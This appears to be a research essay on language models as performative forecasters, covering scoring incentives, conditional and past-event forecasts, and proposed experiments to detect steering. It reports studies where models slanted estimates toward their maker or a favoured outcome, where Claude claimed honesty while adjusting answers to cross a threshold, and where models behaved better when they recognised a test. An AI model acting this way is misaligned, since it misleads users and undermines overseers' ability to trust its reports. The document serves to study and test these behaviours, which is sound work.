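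Even when the question is well posed, ordinary scoring can reward a false answer. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. Suppose the options are projects, and a firm always chooses the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the firm to the better project and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for the better project and 25% for the other, the firm chooses the worse one, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The forecast for the chosen project is correct and nobody tests the false one, so a forecaster could steer every decision this way and still have an excellent record.

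Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, and less for accuracy. This gives the forecaster the same goals as the person making the decision, which helps only users who share those goals. Alternatively, the firm could estimate how far the forecast was from the true probability and score only that gap, so forecasters gain nothing from easy questions. Estimating the gap requires at least two outcomes for each option tried, so this wouldn't work for a single election. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. Making the event easier to predict would also help a predictor's rivals, so no predictor should gain from it.

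A model that imitates tournament players and traders may have few conditional forecasts to learn from. Prediction markets have been slow to offer them, partly because they must refund traders when the condition isn't met.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model to predict what would happen in a world where nobody sees its forecast, so that the forecast can't affect the outcome. They worry that the model might infer that a deceptive AI had taken over such a world, because people rarely ignore a powerful forecasting system.

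They prefer a version in which users promise in advance to discard the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain number. The model would then predict what happens when that number comes up, which is unlikely but not strange. The model might still treat that number as evidence that someone had tampered with the generator. It might also predict that people in that world would take the unlikely number as a sign that they were in a simulation and act differently.

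A more serious doubt concerns other predictors. Suppose a bank discards its model's forecast of a run unread, but another company's model works out what the forecast would have been and publishes it. Depositors then react to the forecast anyway. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, to avoid this, the model would probably have to predict a world with no powerful AI at all. The real world is further from that than when they wrote in 2023, because several companies now sell AI forecasts.

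The condition is also meant for a model that takes account of its own influence, so it may not remove a slant the model copies from forecasters. To avoid that slant, it would make more sense to have the model imitate an author who expected no readers, such as a central bank economist writing a confidential forecast, though whether this would work is conjecture. And if a user publishes a forecast made for a world without readers, people may react and make it wrong, as with the city's 2,000 infections.

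### Questions about the past

A forecast can't change something that has already happened, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking only about the past. Users could ask about the months between the end of the model's training data and when the model was built. The outcomes from those months are fixed but aren't in the training data. Or users could describe a past that differs from the real one and ask what would have followed. The second approach allows many more questions, but the model has to disregard information from its training data about what really happened.

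Experiments suggest that models are bad at forecasting as if they didn't know what happened later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. If the models had followed the instruction, they should have done about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavily reported events are harder to ignore.

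Differences in question difficulty don't explain the gap well. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204, although the two models were about equally accurate on later events. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, yet 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no forbidden information.

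Li and colleagues tested only real pasts, but a model must also ignore what it knows to invent a different one. If it knows the real inflation figure, it may give that figure no matter which author it is imitating, which would hide a slant that appears when it forecasts the future.

Hubinger and colleagues have doubts even about predictions of events that the model hasn't seen. The model may make all its predictions consistent with the fact that it exists, including those about the months before anyone built it. It might also reason that similar models will give similar answers, and choose a forecast that would come true if they all gave it. Hubinger and colleagues think this is possible even when the model is predicting a world that doesn't contain it. They have not observed either behaviour. A model could also imitate a forecaster's slant without any such reasoning. For example, a model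 writing as a governor could understate last winter's inflation as easily as next winter's.

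## How to test whether a model's forecasts steer events

A direct test would have a model answer the same question while imitating different sources or personas, and measure whether its forecasts lean towards the outcome each one wants. A short search of the literature found no such test. The closest experiments change who gains from an answer or whom the model works for, but not which forecaster it imitates.

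### The nearest tests

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. The prompt had three wordings, and within each, only the company's name changed. Each model answered 1,000 times for each company and wording. Claude Opus 4.7's probability was 6.5 percentage points lower on average when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was one of the other five. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. The two GPT models didn't favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability was 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

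The models may have thought the question was about the named company's own prospects, which would justify a different answer. To rule this out, the researchers also showed them a critic's post that tagged one of the companies, then asked how likely any company was to reach human-level general AI with language models. Opus 4.7's answer was still about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic. These answers favour the model's maker, but the researchers never asked the model to write as someone with a stake in the outcome.

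In another task, the model's answer caused an event. The user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it wasn't. Other prompts reversed the causes. An unbiased model's estimates would send money to the good cause half the time. Those of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those of GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that the estimate was honest while revising it until it crossed the threshold, so a test can't rely on what a model writes about its motives.

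The instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its chat product cut this bias by more than half for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, as did a prompt stressing transparency and opposition to deception. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" had little effect on Opus 4.7. This is the best available evidence that conditioning can reduce something like steering, although the tests involved giraffe spots and general instructions rather than inflation and governors.

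*Loyalty Capture* (2026) comes closer to comparing interested and neutral roles. It gave eight models the same information about an investment and changed two sentences that said whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. Models that reported to the chief executive were significantly more likely to recommend cutting the investment when the executive's bonus was at stake, although nobody had told them to protect the bonus. However, the models were giving advice, and forecasts might be less sensitive to such roles.

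### What would count as steering

In the inflation example from earlier, a published forecast r led to inflation of x = 2 + 0.5r. Suppose that without a forecast the public expects 2% and sets prices and wages accordingly. If a forecast is sealed until the year ends, inflation is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3%, so an honest forecaster writes 3%. If the forecast is public and people believe it, the only correct forecast is 4%, since 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

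If an honest forecaster would predict 3% inflation in a sealed forecast and 4% in a published one, a change between the two doesn't prove steering. Forecasters steer when they publish a number that departs from 4% in the direction they favour. A governor who wants low inflation and publishes 3.5% is steering by half a point.

Accuracy can't show whether a forecaster is steering events. The governor's forecast of 3.5% leads to inflation of 3.75%, an error of 0.25 points. An honest forecaster who forgets that readers will react and publishes 3% gets inflation of 3.5%, an error of 0.5 points, so the governor scores better. A long record may not help either. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, one can always find predictions that shape outcomes and are still well calibrated within many different groups of cases. Some of these predictions explain none of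 the variation in outcomes.

The table compares four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Sealed forecast | Published forecast | Distance below 4% when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3% | 4% | 0 |
| Honest, but ignores readers | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| Governor who adjusts to the audience | 3% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| Governor with a fixed slant | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5 |

Both governors steer by the same amount, but their sealed forecasts help to explain why each one does. A sincere belief in low inflation would affect sealed forecasts too, so it can't easily explain the first governor's slant. The second governor's slant could come from a sincere belief, or from a habit that a model copied from public forecasts and repeats in private.

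Outside a toy model, nobody knows that the honest published forecast is 4%, so a test needs a neutral source that answers the same question under the same conditions. If the neutral source also publishes 3%, the language model probably doesn't account for how readers will react to the forecast, and a governor's 3% is not evidence of steering.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal. It varies three features of the prompt, which gives 20 combinations.

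| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Source | None; statistics office; forecaster with a scored record; central bank governor; opposition politician |
| Publication | Published to a large audience; sealed until after the event |
| Question | Readers can affect the outcome; readers can't affect it |

The governor and the politician want readers to expect opposite things, so imitating their motives should move their forecasts apart, which a general taste for drama or caution would not do. The rest of the prompt, including any news articles, has to stay the same. In the comparison of Jerome Powell with a professor, the topic and date changed along with the speaker. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news made models' forecasts more accurate on some subjects and less accurate on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. Giving the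 governor's prompt different articles from the statistician's could therefore produce a gap unrelated to motive.

The prompt should also leave out the user's opinions. *CheatBench* (2026) includes seven forecasts, such as the chance of a crewed Mars landing by 2040, and asks for each one plainly, then again with a line in which the user expresses belief or doubt. A model that moves towards the user's view is deferring to the user, which could look like steering if the user seemed to share the governor's wishes. The benchmark uses these questions because earlier answers to them had moved in both directions, so the results don't show how common such deference is.

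Questions whose answers readers can't affect serve as a control. Examples are rainfall at a weather station and last month's inflation, if statisticians have collected the prices but not yet released the figure. Boeken and colleagues formally define a target as forecast-invariant if its probabilities stay the same whatever forecast someone publishes. An ordinary inflation question fails this test, but "What will inflation be if the public expects 2%?" passes it in the toy model, where the answer is 3% with or without publication, so both kinds of question can cover the same subject. If a governor's answer to the second question fell when the prompt announced publication, an honest allowance for readers' reactions couldn't explain the fall.

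Researchers should score the explanation separately, because an author can give a sound number and still steer readers with the wording. They could remove the numbers and the source's name from each explanation, then ask readers of it for a forecast. The difference between the forecasts from readers of the governor's text and those from readers of the statistician's would measure the influence of the wording. Betley and colleagues did something similar when they replaced every number in a model's reasoning with an X before another model judged it.

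They also showed how to measure the selection of evidence. A user with a job offer asked for research on whether interesting work matters, but not for a recommendation. When the offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about how employees can make dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic. Counting which facts appear under each source would reveal the same kind of selection in forecasts.

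### How many forecasts it would take

Suppose the governor's forecasts are 0.1 percentage points lower than the statistician's on average, and that forecasts from each source have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.1² = 392

forecasts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the shift to 0.05 points would quadruple the number to 1,568.

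Testing whether the governor adjusts to the audience requires more forecasts. The test compares the gap between governor and statistician when the forecasts are published with the gap when they are sealed. Four averages contribute noise instead of two, so detecting a change of 0.1 points in the gap takes 784 forecasts in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in all. A language model can easily produce that many. Prompts full of current data would probably require far fewer, since forecasts in the simulated European survey hardly varied.

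Finding enough questions is harder. Asking one question 392 times precisely measures the shift for that question and wording, but the result may not apply to others. In the test with the critic's post, Gemini gave a probability 3.9 points lower when the tag was Google, but most of the gap came from one of the three wordings. A convincing experiment would use many questions and count each question, rather than each answer, as one observation.

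### Predictions that someone promises to act on

Hubinger and colleagues suggested a simpler test in a list of ways to check whether a model behaves like an agent with goals. Researchers tell the model they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. Then they ask again, but say they will ignore the answer.

In the first version, many answers can be correct, because the researchers will run whichever experiment the model names. An honest model could give any of these answers, so its choice may reveal a preference. A model that wants to be right has a reason to name a simple experiment with an obvious result. In the second version, naming an experiment doesn't make it happen, and the best answer is whatever the researchers would have done anyway. If the model names simple experiments more often in the first version than in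 the second, that would suggest it was using its influence to make its predictions come true.

The model would have acquired that motive from rewards for accuracy rather than by imitating a forecaster. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that the motive could arise without anyone training for it, if a model searches through possible predictions and chooses the one with the best expected score.

The test could also be adapted to check whether a model imitates a forecaster's motives, though this too is a proposal. A company could promise to raise its prices by whatever percentage the model predicts, so that every plausible answer would come true. Researchers could then see whether the model predicts a smaller rise when imitating a governor than when imitating a statistician.

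Hubinger and colleagues warn that a text predictor imitating someone with goals would also score highly on such tests. They suggest comparing the model with people, since a model much more goal-directed than a person is probably not just imitating one. The tests also measure only behaviour, so a deceptive model could pass by hiding its preference.

### Rerunning a simulated world

Researchers can run a simulation once with a forecast revealed and once with it sealed, a comparison they can't make with real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a forecasting test built on Freeciv, the strategy game mentioned earlier. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60, with tables of each civilisation's cities, technologies and treasury, and predict its state at intervals up to turn 270. The game then continues, and the predictions are checked against what happens.

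One test of causal forecasts reran saved games with a single change, either giving a civilisation a republican government or adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts of the altered game on average when the prompt described the change. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 received a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score stayed almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. With the real change of government, its score worsened sharply to 0.360. The model was therefore reacting to the content of the condition rather than to the word "if", but its reaction made its forecasts less accurate.

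The same method could measure the effect of a forecast. Researchers would copy a saved game and show the players in one copy a forecast that a civilisation will go bankrupt, while the players in another copy see no forecast. The forecast's effect would be the difference in how often the civilisation goes bankrupt. Repeating this with forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on would show how the frequency of bankruptcy changes with the forecast, and which forecasts are self-consistent. Researchers could then measure how far a persona's published forecast is from a known honest one, as in the toy model.

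One run of each copy wouldn't be enough, because luck also affects the game. ForecastBench-Sim suggests running the same starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. Distinguishing a 55% chance of bankruptcy from a 50% one, with the same error rates as before, would take about 1,560 runs of each copy.

Freeciv's players currently follow fixed rules and can't read a forecast. Researchers would have to program them to react to forecasts or replace them with language models. If researchers programmed the reaction, they would know exactly what an honest forecast would be, but they would have chosen how readily the players believe forecasts. Language models might react more realistically, but nobody knows how closely their reactions would match those of depositors or trade unions.

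### Outcomes that leak into the test

Researchers often test forecasts on past events to avoid waiting for results. If the model learned the outcomes in training, that knowledge could hide a slant, as described earlier. It could also create a false one, though this is conjecture. A statistics office's name might prompt the model to recall the published figure while a columnist's name did not, and the gap between the two forecasts would then look like an effect of the columnist's motive.

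*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, shows how to detect this kind of leakage. One prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005, listed the current American interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. It also told the model not to use any knowledge of events after May 2002. A second prompt contained the same figures and instruction but gave the date as February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts in both cases, since it has the same information.

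The test covered three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version and variable. All three failed for interest rates, inflation and growth, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one, usually because they recognised the start of a recession. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often sounded as if the model had used only the figures in the prompt.

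In a second test, the models could use any information from up to the stated date. They failed this too, but the cause could be legitimate background knowledge, such as the fact that the economy was recovering from the pandemic in May 2021. Failing the first test isn't conclusive either, because a model might react to the year 2030 itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the fake date. For most dates, this changed the forecasts much less than switching between real and fake dates did. Passing wouldn't prove that a model is free of leakage.

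A steering experiment can use questions about future events, because it compares forecasts from different sources with each other. Researchers need past events only if they also want to measure accuracy. For models that search the web, *OracleProto* (2026) then offers some protection against leaked outcomes. It accepts a question only if the model's training data ended by the forecast date and the event came later, and it screens search results using a date filter that the model can't control. This protection relies on developers' stated training dates being right.

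Even on questions about future events, a model may find a prediction market's price in its training data or search results and copy it, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). If the governor and the statistician both copied the market, their forecasts would agree even if their motives differed. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring what they add to it. Researchers could run a steering experiment once with the price in every prompt and once with searches blocked, to see whether copying the market was hiding a slant.

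### Recognised tests and role-play

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Betley and colleagues repeated the donation bets, this time telling the models in an opening sentence that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The bias fell for almost every model. It nearly vanished in Opus 4.7 and reversed slightly in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Filtering out answers that mention a test may not be enough, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. A judge found clear signs of suspicion in only about 5% of Opus 4.8's full reasoning.

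A prompt that includes the line "your forecast will be published" and asks about a bank run may look like a test. An editor's request for a column would convey publication more naturally, and the heading of a confidential memo would do the same for secrecy. Researchers could also add a version that openly tells the model it is being tested. If the slant shrank in that version, the other results might also understate how much the model steers in ordinary use.

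Role-play can instead exaggerate a slant. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed models a random number between 0 and 1 and had them send a message to a receiver, who would choose an action based on the message. The receiver's goal was to match the action to the number, but the rules rewarded the model for getting an action that was higher by a fixed amount. Economic theory predicts vague messages in this game, because a receiver who knows the rules would see through precise exaggeration. The models mostly reported the true number plus the fixed amount. When the fixed amount was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

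A motive written into the prompt can itself produce a slant. If a prompt told a model to be a governor who wants people to expect low inflation, a low forecast would mostly show that the model had followed instructions. The prompts in a steering experiment should therefore name the governor or the central bank's website without stating a motive, so that any slant has to come from what the model learned in training.

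Even then the model might produce a caricature, which can be checked against the human record. The European Central Bank's forecasts were too low by at most 0.37 points when inflation was high, so a simulated governor who lowered every forecast by two points would be imitating a stereotype of central bankers rather than their published forecasts. The prompt that names no source matters most for ordinary use, because most users never name one. A large slant under the governor's name would be weak evidence about the forecasts those users get if it disappeared without the name.
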